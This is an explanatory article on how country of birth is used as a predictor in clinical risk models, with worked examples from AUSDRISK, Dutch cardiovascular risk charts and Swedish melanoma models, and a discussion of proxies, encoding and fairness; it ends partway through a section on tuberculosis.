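# Country of birth as a predictor in clinical risk models: proxies, error rates and fairness

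## Clinical risk models and what "country of birth" records

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease, will develop one, or will die within a stated period. Doctors use these models to decide whom to test, monitor more closely or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting this kind of research, lists well-known examples, including the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for bone fractures. Researchers publish thousands more every year. Typical inputs are age, sex, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. Some models also use the patient's country of birth directly, as an Australian diabetes score does, and some use migrant background, a category based on the birthplaces of the patient and their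 parents.

A patient's birthplace is easy to ask for and doesn't change. But it is hard for a doctor to know what to infer from it, because people born in the same country can differ in ancestry, language, income and the number of years they spent there.

### From patient data to a decision

A model's predictors are the information it uses to make a prediction, and its label is the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. A label can be wrong, as when a patient with undiagnosed diabetes is recorded as not having diabetes.

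Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. In logistic regression, the traditional method, this means finding a weight for each predictor. The model multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −2.2 gives about 10%. Machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, often with no simple equation to inspect, but they still output a probability.

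Nobody can measure a patient's 10% risk directly, the way a nurse measures blood pressure. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that a model estimates risk from how often the outcome occurred among other people with similar features, and that there are many ways to define "similar". With different predictors, the same patient can get a very different risk.

To act on the probability, someone has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient is offered a test, treatment or programme. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing it on medical rather than statistical grounds. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery at a predicted risk of 10% or more. The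 odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so a surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. But discussions with clinicians in different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four cells. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, so the base rate is 10%.

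| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Below the threshold | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%. The two always add up to 100%.
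- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags anyway: 180 of 900, or 20%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 80 of 260, or about 31%.

Sensitivity and the two error rates are calculated by grouping patients according to what happened to them, which nobody knows on the day of the prediction. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, so it is the figure that matters to someone who has just heard that she is at high risk.

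The model in the invented table catches four cases in five, and its positive predictive value is only 31% mostly because the base rate is low. *Prediction of In-Hospital Respiratory Support Among Children Aged 2–59 Months* (2026) reports almost the same positive predictive value for a model of childhood pneumonia in southern Vietnam, where only 8.6% of the children needed breathing support. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. Its false positive rate was 36%, well above the 20% in the invented table, but its positive predictive value was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer.

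Plain accuracy is an even worse guide when the outcome is rare, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) also stresses. The model in the table classifies 800 patients correctly, fewer than the 900 that a model would classify correctly if it flagged nobody.

### Calibration and discriminative ability

The error rates all depend on where the threshold sits. Calibration and discriminative ability describe the probabilities themselves.

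Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. The simplest check is the observed/expected ratio, which is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 in the test above, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. A model with a good overall ratio can still be poorly calibrated for some groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk each and 100 of them have the outcome, a ratio of 1. If 36 of those events occur among 200 people born abroad and 64 among the other 800, the ratio is 1.8 for people born abroad and 0.8 for the rest. Van Calster and colleagues consider perfect calibration for every combination of predictors "practically unachievable", so anyone checking a model has to choose which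 groups to examine.

Discriminative ability is how well the model ranks people. Its usual measure, the AUROC or C-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect ranking 1, and ADNEX 0.91. Only the order counts. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91, while even women at extremely high risk would drop below the surgical threshold. (Statisticians usually call this property just "discrimination", an unlucky word in any debate about fairness.)

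### Birthplace and its neighbours

*Country of birth (extended) and ethnic group*, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), defines country of birth for the 2021 census of England and Wales as the country in which a person was born, and ethnic group as the one the person "feels they belong to". Country of birth can be checked against a birth certificate, but only the person can report their ethnic group. Citizenship is a legal tie to a state, which people can gain or lose. Immigration status is the legal basis on which a non-citizen lives in a country, and ancestry is descent. Race is a contested classification, often based on appearance, and the Scottish Public Health Observatory (ScotPHO) finds in *Ethnic minorities* that there is no agreed set of objective categories for it.

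A person's country of birth often matches their ancestry, nationality and main language, but not always. For example, a woman born in Nairobi to Indian parents who has lived in Britain since childhood has Indian ancestry, probably holds a British passport, and may speak English or Gujarati as her main language. According to Birmingham City Council's *Kenyan Profile* (2022), around 60% of Kenyans in the UK are Kenyan-Indian. The council's *Kenyan Community Health Profile* reports that among Kenya-born residents of England and Wales in 2021, 89% held a UK passport, 77% described their national identity as British only, and 16% had Gujarati as their main language. A model with "born in Kenya" as a predictor puts this woman in the same group as Black Kenyans who arrived last year.

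Ethnicity does not identify a person's birthplace either. Of people in the Indian ethnic group in England and Wales in 2011, 42.9% were born in the UK, 43.7% in Asia or the Middle East and 11.9% in Africa, according to UK government figures. Some people born in India are not ethnically Indian. *Cancer mortality in Indian and British ethnic immigrants from the Indian subcontinent* (1995) followed both Indian migrants and people of British descent who grew up there and mostly left by the time of independence. The second group's tropical childhood and European ancestry made them useful for separating the effects of early environment from those of genes.

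Birthplace and ethnicity can each provide information that the other lacks. *Mortality, ethnicity, and country of birth on a national scale, 2001–2013* (2018) compared age-adjusted death rates in Scotland, with the rate for White Scottish people born in the UK or Ireland set at 100. The rate was 68 (interval 46 to 101) for African men born outside the UK and Ireland, and 167 (106 to 262) for African men born there. The groups were small and the intervals wide, but the intervals do not overlap. A model that included ethnicity but not country of birth would give both groups the same adjustment.

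An adoptee's country of birth may reflect her ancestry but not her upbringing. A girl born in Colombia and adopted by a Dutch couple at three months has Colombian ancestry, but Dutch citizenship, a Dutch diet and Dutch as her first language. Heart disease in her adoptive father's family is no guide to her own risk. Her birthplace entry is the same as that of a woman who moved from Bogotá to the Netherlands at forty. A model that uses "born in Colombia" as a proxy for inherited risk may be roughly right about the girl, but one that uses it as a proxy for childhood infection or difficulty talking to doctors is wrong.

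The country code for a person's birthplace can change when a country breaks up or a new one forms. Someone born in Sarajevo in 1980 was born in Yugoslavia. The 2021 census form asked for the country's current name, so they would answer Bosnia and Herzegovina, but a hospital that copies an old passport may record something else. ONS has no birthplace figures for South Sudan in 2001 or 2011, because the country became independent only in July 2011, a few months after that year's census.

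Birthplace also differs from immigrant status, in both the legal and everyday senses. Many people born abroad have lived in their present country for most of their lives. *Ethnicity as a risk factor for gambling disorder* counted 168 people in its data who were born in Norway but did not hold Norwegian citizenship.

Migrant background takes account of parents' birthplace as well as a person's own. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch version. Officials assigned a "Western" or "non-Western" migration background to any citizen who was born abroad or had a parent born abroad. They classed Afrikaners of Dutch descent from South Africa as non-Western, and people with Japanese or Indonesian backgrounds as Western. The grandchildren of migrants were not counted as having a migration background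 because both their parents were born in the Netherlands. The country has since dropped the Western/non-Western split. Birthplace still has advantages over self-description, since it is easy to measure and to compare across studies. Self-descriptions can also change, and 23% of people in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched category between the 1991 and 2001 UK censuses.

### Who records birthplace, and who records race or ethnicity

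Which variable ends up in a model depends a good deal on what the local records happen to hold.

The Netherlands and Norway rely on birthplace. Dutch researchers take it from Statistics Netherlands and derive "ethnicity" from it. *Large health disparities in cardiovascular death in men and women*, a study of The Hague, based the category on the person's own or the mother's country of birth, or on the father's if the mother was Dutch. No values were missing from 2007 to 2018. Neither this study nor the Norwegian one had access to self-reported ethnicity.

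British general practice records ethnicity far more often than country of birth. Axson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*, searched the records of about 17 million patients. They found a code for country of birth in 3.65% of them and one for language in 43%, while earlier studies of the same databases found ethnicity for more than 80%. (The 3.65% seems inconsistent with the figures for the two databases that make up the total, 0.98% and 1.31%, but all three are very low.) To compare the records with the census, Axson and colleagues counted every patient without a code as born in the UK. That is a sensible default for a population count, but in a risk model it would misclassify most migrants as UK-born. England's death register, at least in 2014, held country of birth but not ethnicity, so *Does Ethnicity Affect Where People with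 Cancer Die?* used country of birth that year.

Elsewhere in Europe, citizenship often takes the place of both. *Registry data for cross-country comparisons of migrants' healthcare utilization in the EU*, a 2009 survey, found usable healthcare registers in 11 countries. Five recorded only citizenship, one recorded only country of birth, and five recorded both. *Social and health epidemiology of immigrants in Germany* (2016) reports that many official German health sources recorded only nationality, so naturalised migrants could not be distinguished from other German citizens. *Recommendations for collecting and analysing migration-related determinants in public health research* (2023) now lists country of birth among the minimum items for German health surveys. *Ethnicity recording in health and social care data collections in Ireland* (Hannigan, Villarroel and colleagues, 2019) notes that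 Ireland is one of only three EU countries that oblige public bodies to collect equality data. Even so, *An updated scoping review of migrant health research in Ireland* (2024) found that only 14 of 97 Irish data collections recorded ethnicity, and 10 of those also recorded country of birth.

The United States has a federal standard for race and ethnicity data, but Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a New England survey in which a third of 169 public health data systems did not follow it. Birthplace data tends to come from outside the clinic. *Country of Birth, Race, Ethnicity, and Prenatal Depression* (2025), by researchers at a large Californian health system, took birthplace mainly from state birth records and used the system's own patient files as the second source. US birth certificates show whether a mother was born abroad, but those used in *Preterm Birth Risk and Maternal Nativity,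 Ethnicity, and Race* (2024) did not show how long she had lived in the country.

The same habits appear in research on fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Forty-seven of them defined groups by race or ethnicity, and seven by region or nationality.

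### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that carries information about something that nobody measured or that the developers chose not to use. Country of birth has no direct effect on the body, so if it helps to predict disease, it does so because it is correlated with things that do have an effect, or with things that change who gets a diagnosis.

Paulus and Kent see an uncomfortable overlap between prediction and prejudice, since both judge a person by their group. A proxy makes this problem worse, because the patient may only appear to belong to the group it stands for.

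In a hypothetical group of 100 Kenya-born patients in Britain, 60 are of Indian descent and have a 15% risk of some disease, and the other 40 have a 5% risk. A model without birthplace gives them all a 6% risk, so it predicts 6 cases, but 11 occur. Adding birthplace raises everyone's predicted risk to 11%. The model is now perfectly calibrated for the Kenya-born as a group, and its average error is smaller. But its prediction for the 40 lower-risk patients is now six percentage points too high instead of one. If the threshold for a test is 10%, all 40 get a test because other people born in Kenya have a higher risk. Removing birthplace would make their predictions nearly right again, but it would leave the 60 patients with a 15% risk below the threshold.

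## How country of birth enters a model

Country of birth can be a scored question in a risk model, the reason for choosing one country's risk chart over another's, or one of thousands of variables in a national register. Scored questions are the easiest to analyse because anyone can redo the arithmetic by hand.

### A question with points

AUSDRISK is a questionnaire for estimating an Australian adult's chance of developing type 2 diabetes within five years. The Australian government adopted it in 2008. Chen, Magliano and colleagues (2010, *AUSDRISK*) built it from a national survey of adults aged 25 or over, who were examined in 1999–2000 and again five years later. Of their 6,060 participants, all without diagnosed diabetes at the start, 362 developed it.

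In Chen and colleagues' model, ethnicity was "classified using country of birth", except that interviewers asked separately about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander heritage. For migrants, the ethnicity predictor therefore records only country of birth, and an Australian-born child of Indian parents would have counted as Australian.

They compared groups with odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of an outcome by another's. The odds are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who don't. Compared with people of Australian or New Zealand origin, and after adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio for new diabetes was 2.38 (interval 1.53 to 3.70) for people with a southern European background and 2.13 (1.35 to 3.36) for those with an Asian background. The intervals are wide partly because there were few migrants, as more than 85% of the people in the original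 survey were born in Australia, New Zealand or the United Kingdom.

Two other groups were too small for Chen and colleagues to estimate their risk of developing diabetes. Only 42 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people attended the second examination, so the researchers used data from the first, which had 11,247 participants, to calculate an odds ratio of 3.81 (1.85 to 7.85) for already having diabetes. There were only 16 Pacific Islanders, so the researchers assigned them the Indigenous figure, citing considerable other evidence that their risk is very high. They then merged all four groups into one high-risk category with a single weight.

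A weight in a logistic regression is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so we can roughly estimate how the merger affected the points. The logarithm of 2.13 is 0.76 and that of 3.81 is 1.34, so if an Asian background is worth two points, an Indigenous background would be worth about three and a half. This is only a guide, because these ratios account only for age and sex, and the final model has seven other predictors, including ethnicity itself. Chen and colleagues concede that the merged category may not capture the excess risk of Indigenous and Pacific people.

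The Australian Department of Health's background note for users, *Australian Type 2 Diabetes Risk Assessment Tool (AUSDRISK)*, is more reassuring. It argues that the score probably reflects Indigenous people's high risk, because their average total is much higher than any other ethnic group's. But a high average can come entirely from the other questions. An Aboriginal woman and a woman born in Greece with equal points on every other question get the same predicted risk, and 42 people are far too few to show whether their actual risks are equal.

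To get from weights to points, Chen and colleagues divided each weight by the smallest one in the model, doubled the result and rounded it:

points = round(2 × weight / smallest weight)

Suppose the smallest weight is 0.35. A predictor with a weight of 0.40 comes to 2.29 and gets 2 points, while one with a weight of 0.55 comes to 3.14 and gets 3. The high-risk category got 2 points, so its weight can't have been more than about 25% larger than the smallest in the model. Daily smoking, physical inactivity and taking blood pressure medication also get 2 points each.

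The total runs from 0 to 35, and the official form classes 12 or more as "high risk". At that threshold, the score had a sensitivity of 74.0%, a false positive rate of 32.3% and a positive predictive value of 12.7%. Chen and colleagues singled out 12 because the sum of sensitivity and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) is highest there. Van Calster and colleagues warn against statistical reasons of this kind, and Chen and colleagues note that the right threshold also depends on the cost and feasibility of the prevention programme.

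### The same score with different regions

The groups have changed since 2010. The Australian Department of Health's *The Australian Type 2 Diabetes Risk Assessment Tool (AUSDRISK)* (2025) is the current printed form. Diabetes Australia's *Diabetes Risk Calculator* is an online version for the public, and MDCalc's *Australian Type 2 Diabetes Risk (AUSDRISK) Assessment Tool* is one for clinicians.

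| Version | Descent or heritage | Regions of birth listed besides Australia and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander, Pacific Islander | Southern Europe, Asia |
| Australian Department of Health | Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander, Pacific Islander, Maori | Southern Europe, Asia, Middle East, North Africa |
| Diabetes Australia | Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander, Maori | Asia, Middle East, North Africa |
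| MDCalc | "Ethnicity" | No birthplace question |

Chen and colleagues' description of the merged category does not include the Middle East or North Africa, unless they counted the Middle East as part of Asia. The printed form also adds Maori people, giving 2 points for Maori descent, although most Maori people in the original survey were probably in the comparison group, "Australian or New Zealand origin".

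The online calculator has no option for southern Europe, although that migrant group had the highest odds ratio. A woman born in Sicily has to choose "Other". If "Other" scores 0 online, as it does on the printed form, she gets 2 points fewer online than on paper, and so does a woman born in Samoa.

Descent and birthplace are separate questions on the printed form, each worth 2 points, so a person of Maori descent born in Singapore gets 4. Chen and colleagues' model had one category and a maximum of 2. The highest possible total on the form is therefore 38 rather than 35. (The remaining extra point is for not eating fruit or vegetables every day. It didn't predict diabetes in the final model, but the developers of the public version added it as a health message.)

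On its results page, Diabetes Australia describes the first five questions (age, gender, descent, region of birth and family history) as "genetic factors". Birthplace is at best a proxy for genes. For example, British children born in colonial India would all have scored 2 points for it.

### Two points either side of a threshold

Three hypothetical women each fill in the printed form at age 50. All three are physically inactive, smoke every day, eat vegetables daily, take no blood pressure medication, have never had a high blood sugar reading and have a parent with diabetes. The first woman was born in Australia to a family of British descent. The second was born in India and is of Indian descent. The third is the second woman's daughter, who was born in Australia and fills in the form a generation later.

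| | Born in Australia, British descent | Born in India | Her Australian-born daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 45–54 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Female | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Region of birth | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Parent with diabetes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Daily smoker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waist of 78 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **13** | **11** |
| Total with a waist of 85 cm | 11 | 17 | 15 |

According to the Australian Department of Health, about one person in 30 with a score of 9 to 11 will develop diabetes within five years, and about one in 14 with a score of 12 to 15. People with 12 or more should see a doctor about a blood test. People with 6 to 11 should discuss the score with their doctor and work on their habits. So the woman born in India is advised to see a doctor about a blood test, but her daughter, who gives the same other answers and shares at least half her ancestry, isn't.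 The 2 points make no difference to the advice for a woman who goes from 12 to 14, because she stays in the same risk band.

The bottom row differs because the waist limits depend on descent, not birthplace. Women of Asian descent score 4 points for a waist of 80 to 90 cm, while other women score nothing below 88 cm. A waist of 85 cm therefore puts the daughter well above the threshold. The form classes her as Asian in one question and as Australian in another. On MDCalc, where the input is ethnicity, a doctor could reasonably count her as Asian throughout and get a score of 13 for the example with the smaller waist.

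### Choosing a chart

Country of birth can also affect a prediction without being a predictor in the model. Doctors often estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by looking up age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking on a chart. Developers publish versions of the same chart for different countries or regions, adjusted to how common cardiovascular disease is there. A doctor in Amsterdam with a patient born in Morocco could use the Dutch chart or the Moroccan one, and the same measurements could give a different risk on each.

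*Cardiovascular Risk Estimation Based on Country-of-Birth- and Country-of-Residence-Specific Scores* (Osei-Yeboah, Moll van Charante and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches in 13,794 people aged 40 to 70 from HELIUS, a large health study of Amsterdam's main ethnic groups. Of these, 2,960 were Dutch and the rest had Surinamese, Ghanaian, Moroccan or Turkish backgrounds. The researchers classified every migrant as low, moderate or high risk using both the Dutch chart and the chart for their country of birth, and did this for three families of charts (SCORE2, Globorisk and the World Health Organization's). The country-of-birth charts generally put migrants at higher risk than the Dutch ones.

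They measured agreement between the two sortings with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two charts agree about 90% of people and would agree about 80% by luck, kappa is 0.5. These are the results for the versions that use blood tests:

| Background | WHO | SCORE2 | Globorisk |
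|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanaian | 0.78 | not available | 0.00 |
| African Surinamese | 0.76 | not available | 0.02 |
| South-Asian Surinamese | 0.75 | not available | 0.01 |
| Moroccan | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

For Turkish participants, the choice between the Dutch and Turkish charts matters a lot with the WHO family and much less with SCORE2. The zeros for Globorisk look dramatic but are partly an artefact. The Dutch Globorisk chart put 99.5% of people at low risk, and when one chart puts everybody in the same category, kappa is zero whatever the other one does. (The study's classification tables add up to between 18,000 and just over 20,000 people, not 13,794, so the percentages may describe a larger sample.)

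The doctor's choice of chart family can matter as much as the choice of country. With Dutch settings throughout, the share of participants classed as high risk ranged from none under Globorisk to 13.0% under Framingham, an older American score.

Osei-Yeboah and colleagues compared the charts' predictions with each other and had no record of who later had a heart attack, so their results can't show which chart is right. Suppose the Dutch chart predicts 50 events among 1,000 Moroccan-born residents and the Moroccan chart predicts 90. If 50 events occur, the Dutch chart is well calibrated. If 70 occur, both are wrong, with observed/expected ratios of 1.4 and 0.78. Kappa would be the same in either case. Osei-Yeboah and colleagues suspect that the Dutch charts underestimate migrants' risk and the birth-country charts overestimate it. This is plausible, but they can't test it with their data.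 The earlier outcome studies they cite don't settle the question either. After a first cardiovascular illness, ethnic minority patients in the Netherlands had higher mortality than Dutch patients, while migrants in Denmark survived as well as the Danish-born or better.

Birthplace is also a crude basis for choosing a chart. African and South-Asian Surinamese participants got the same Surinamese chart despite their different ancestries. The researchers assigned charts by ethnic group, so the 271 second-generation participants (2% of the sample) got the chart for their family's country of origin. They were too few to affect the results much, but this would matter in a younger sample, and someone would have to decide whether "country of birth" includes a parent's.

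### Turning countries into numbers

Developers who work with registers or insurance records, as a group in Ontario did for diabetes, may have the exact country of birth for millions of people. But a regression needs numeric inputs, so they first have to turn some 200 countries into numbers.

Numbering countries alphabetically is a bad way to encode them, because a regression would treat the numbers as quantities and give Zimbabwe a value a hundred times Albania's. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods that developers mostly use instead.

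One-hot encoding makes a separate column for each country, with a 1 for people born there and a 0 for everyone else. A logistic regression then gives each country its own weight, which takes a lot of data to estimate. The 362 diabetes cases used to develop AUSDRISK would average fewer than two per country across 200 countries, and nearly all of them were in people born in a handful of places.

Target encoding uses a single column. It replaces the name of the country with the share of people born there who had the outcome in the training data.

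In *Predicting Melanoma Impact on the Swedish Healthcare System from the Adult Population*, Gillstedt, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) used registers covering 6,036,186 adults to predict who would be diagnosed with melanoma within five years. Swedish registers contain no information on ethnicity or race. The predictors included region of birth, whether the person's parents were born in Sweden, income, education and thousands of diagnosis and prescription codes. They grouped countries into regions and one-hot encoded them, so each region became a column in the data. The last column of the table below shows the value target encoding would have given each region instead, calculated from the paper's counts for the whole population.

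| Region of birth | People | Melanoma cases | Target code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5,217,837 | 36,254 | 0.69% |
| Other Nordic countries | 202,186 | 1,144 | 0.57% |
| Other EU countries | 149,751 | 710 | 0.47% |
| North America | 16,179 | 50 | 0.31% |
| Rest of Europe | 148,706 | 268 | 0.18% |
| South America | 43,262 | 46 | 0.11% |
| Other or unknown | 54,047 | 47 | 0.09% |
| Asia | 204,218 | 63 | 0.03% |

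Their best model used gradient boosting, which adds up the output of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Older than 60?", and the encoding determines which questions about birthplace are possible. With one-hot columns, a tree can separate only one region at a time, by asking "Born in Asia?" and then "Born in South America?". With target codes, a single question ("Code below 0.15%?") separates Asia, South America and "other or unknown" from everybody else. The tree then groups countries only by how similar their past rates were.

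Trees can also use birthplace for some patients and ignore it for others. In AUSDRISK, being born in India adds 2 points at any age, whereas a tree can first separate out people over 60 and then split on birthplace only within that group. This may be more accurate, but it makes the effect of birthplace much harder to determine.

### Small countries

Target encoding is unreliable when the data include few people from a country. If only one person in the data was born in Bhutan, the code for Bhutan is that person's outcome. With 50 people from a country where the true risk is 0.64% (the average in the Swedish data), the typical random error in the code is about 1.1 percentage points, nearly twice the risk itself.

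The usual remedy is smoothing, which blends the country's own rate with the rate for everyone:

code = λ × (country's rate) + (1 − λ) × (overall rate), where λ = n / (n + m)

Here *n* is the number of people from that country, and *m* is a number the developer picks, with larger values giving more smoothing. With *m* at 1,000, a country with 50 people and one melanoma has a raw rate of 2% and a smoothed code of 0.70%. A region as large as Asia stays at 0.03%.

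Smoothing solves the noise problem, but it pulls the codes for countries with few people in the data towards the majority's rate. For example, an Asian country with 50 people in the Swedish data and no melanomas gets a code of 0.61%, close to the figure for people born in Sweden and about 20 times that for Asia as a whole. The overall rate is a poor guess for these 50 people because 86% of the population was born in Sweden. Blending with the rate for the surrounding region would give a better estimate.

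Mougan and colleagues distinguish reducible bias, which comes from small numbers and which more data would fix, from irreducible bias, which reflects real differences in outcome rates between groups and remains however much data there is. Their main experiment used ethnicity to predict risk categories for reoffending among American defendants. Adding ethnicity improved the ranking of defendants but widened the gaps in error rates between ethnic groups. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the target encoding, which like smoothing reduces reliance on small groups, narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. With more noise, discriminative ability dropped sharply among Asian and Native American defendants, each less than 1% of the data, but only slightly among African Americans, who made up 44%. Smoothing made almost no difference to gradient boosting. Small birthplace groups would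 also give unreliable estimates in a medical model, but whether the other results would carry over is an open question.

Grouping countries by hand avoids the noise but creates other problems. Gillstedt and colleagues list no separate region for Africa, so people born in Somalia are presumably in "other or unknown" along with people born in Australia, which has some of the highest melanoma rates in the world. A register entry of "Yugoslavia" could belong to either of two European groups, since Croatia and Slovenia are in the EU and Bosnia is not. They also excluded anyone who had migrated in the nine and a half years before the prediction date. "Born in Asia" in their model therefore means born in Asia and long settled in Sweden, and nobody knows how well the model would work for recent arrivals.

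A country missing from the training data, as South Sudan would be from data collected before 2011, has no one-hot column. Software often handles a patient born there by putting a zero in every country column. If people born in the country of residence are the reference group, with no column of their own, the model then treats that patient as native-born.

### Born abroad, yes or no

The crudest grouping has two categories. In *A five-year risk prediction model of cardiovascular disease*, Dobrosavljevic, Landén and colleagues (2025) followed 33,933 people with bipolar disorder in Sweden and used logistic regression to predict heart disease, stroke and related conditions. One of their 17 predictors was being born outside Sweden, which had an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93). Being born abroad therefore lowers the predicted risk, unlike in AUSDRISK.

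That is enough to change a decision. A Swedish-born patient with a predicted risk of 12% has odds of 0.136. For an otherwise identical patient born in Norway or Iraq, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, which gives 0.105, or a risk of 9.5%. At a threshold of 10%, one of the two that Dobrosavljevic and colleagues tested, only the Swedish-born patient is classed as high risk.

Another predictor in the same model partly cancels this out. The researchers linked patients to their parents, siblings and children to identify a family history of heart disease. Foreign-born patients were more likely to lack this information, so the researchers made "family history missing" a separate predictor, which had an odds ratio of 1.24. For a foreign-born patient with missing family history, this multiplies with the 0.77 for foreign birth to give 0.95, almost no change. Being born abroad therefore lowers the predicted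 risk mainly for migrants whose relatives are also in the Swedish registers. Dobrosavljevic and colleagues find the two results hard to reconcile, and mention that doctors may underdiagnose milder heart disease in immigrants with mental disorders, in which case the 0.77 partly reflects missed diagnoses.

Adding birthplace and seven other predictors to the nine established ones barely changed the model's overall performance. The AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.768, and sensitivity at the 10% threshold stayed at 67%. A predictor can still move individual patients across the threshold without changing these overall measures.

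### What feature importance means

Developers of machine-learning models often publish a ranking of predictors by "importance". A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). For each patient, it estimates how much the prediction changes when a predictor's value is added to the inputs, averaged over every order in which the predictors' values could be added. The ranking is based on the average size of these changes across all patients.

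Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%, and a model predicts a risk of 14% for one patient whether it uses her birthplace, her language or both. Whichever variable is added first raises the prediction by four percentage points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each an importance of two points. If the hospital stops recording language, the importance of birthplace doubles to four points, even though nothing about the patient or her country has changed.

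Average importance also understates large effects on small groups. If birthplace raises the predicted risk by five points for 3% of patients, its average importance is only about 0.3 points. It ranks below a predictor that shifts everyone's risk by half a point, although it may determine whether those 3% get a test. One-hot encoding makes birthplace look even less important by splitting its importance across many columns, which a reader has to add up.

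A related published example concerns ethnicity rather than birthplace. In *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built separate models of pregnancy complications for Sweden, Chile and Singapore. Social and demographic predictors, such as age, ethnicity and household income, ranked highest in the Swedish and Singaporean models, while medical predictors, such as blood pressure drugs, counted for more in the Chilean model. Li and colleagues warn that the rankings don't measure causal strength and partly reflect which variables each country's data included. They also filled in missing categorical values with the most common category, which for birthplace would record most people with a missing entry as native-born.

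Comparing models with and without a predictor is more informative, but studies rarely do this for birthplace alone. Gillstedt and colleagues added birthplace together with parents' birthplace, income, education and marital status to a gradient boosting model that predicted melanoma from age and sex. The AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.681. Among people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents, the gain was only 0.024, and none of it can come from birthplace because they were all born in the same country. Among everyone else, the gain was 0.069. Birthplace probably accounts for a good part of the difference between the two groups, but income and education may also predict melanoma better among people with a migrant background.

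## What country of birth stands for in the data

In the Swedish registers, people born in Asia had less than a twentieth of the recorded melanoma risk of people born in Sweden. Skin colour, which the registers don't record, probably explains much of the gap. If so, a girl born in Stockholm to Thai parents also has a low melanoma risk, even though her region of birth is "Sweden". By contrast, she avoids most of her parents' tuberculosis risk, because it comes mostly from infections they caught in Thailand.

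The researchers who set up HELIUS, the Amsterdam health study, planned to measure several possible explanations separately. *Unravelling the impact of ethnicity on health in Europe* lists genes, culture, migration history, socio-economic factors and discrimination among them. The table below has a slightly different list and gives a more direct measurement for each item. The last two columns are expectations based on how each pathway works, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

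| What birthplace may stand for | More direct measurement | Fades with years of residence? | Passes to children born in the new country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection before migration | Blood or skin test | Tuberculosis partly, chronic hepatitis B hardly | Sometimes, at birth or at home |
| Ancestry | Skin type, blood sugar, genetic test | No | Yes |
| Income and work after arrival | Income, occupation, housing | Yes, if earnings catch up | Partly |
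| Language and access to care | Preferred language, need for an interpreter, past visits | Usually | Rarely |
| Discrimination | Questionnaire | Not necessarily | Yes, if it depends on looks or name |
| Healthier people migrating | Health on arrival, reason for migrating | Yes | Little |

### Infections caught before migration

The case for using birthplace is strongest for tuberculosis. The bacteria can lie dormant for decades, a state called latent infection. *Development and validation of a prediction algorithm to identify birth in countries* (Fischer, Qian and colleagues, 2022) puts the lifetime risk of illness after infection at 5 to 10% and attributes about 90% of US cases among people born abroad to old infections that became active.

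The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reports tuberculosis rates by both birthplace and race, which makes it possible to compare people of similar ancestry. These are the cases per 100,000 people in 2024, from CDC's *Executive Commentary*:

| Group | Born abroad | Born in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Black | 24.5 | 2.1 |
| Hispanic | 13.1 | 1.6 |
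| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 54.7 | 10.0 |
| Everyone | 15.7 | 0.8 |

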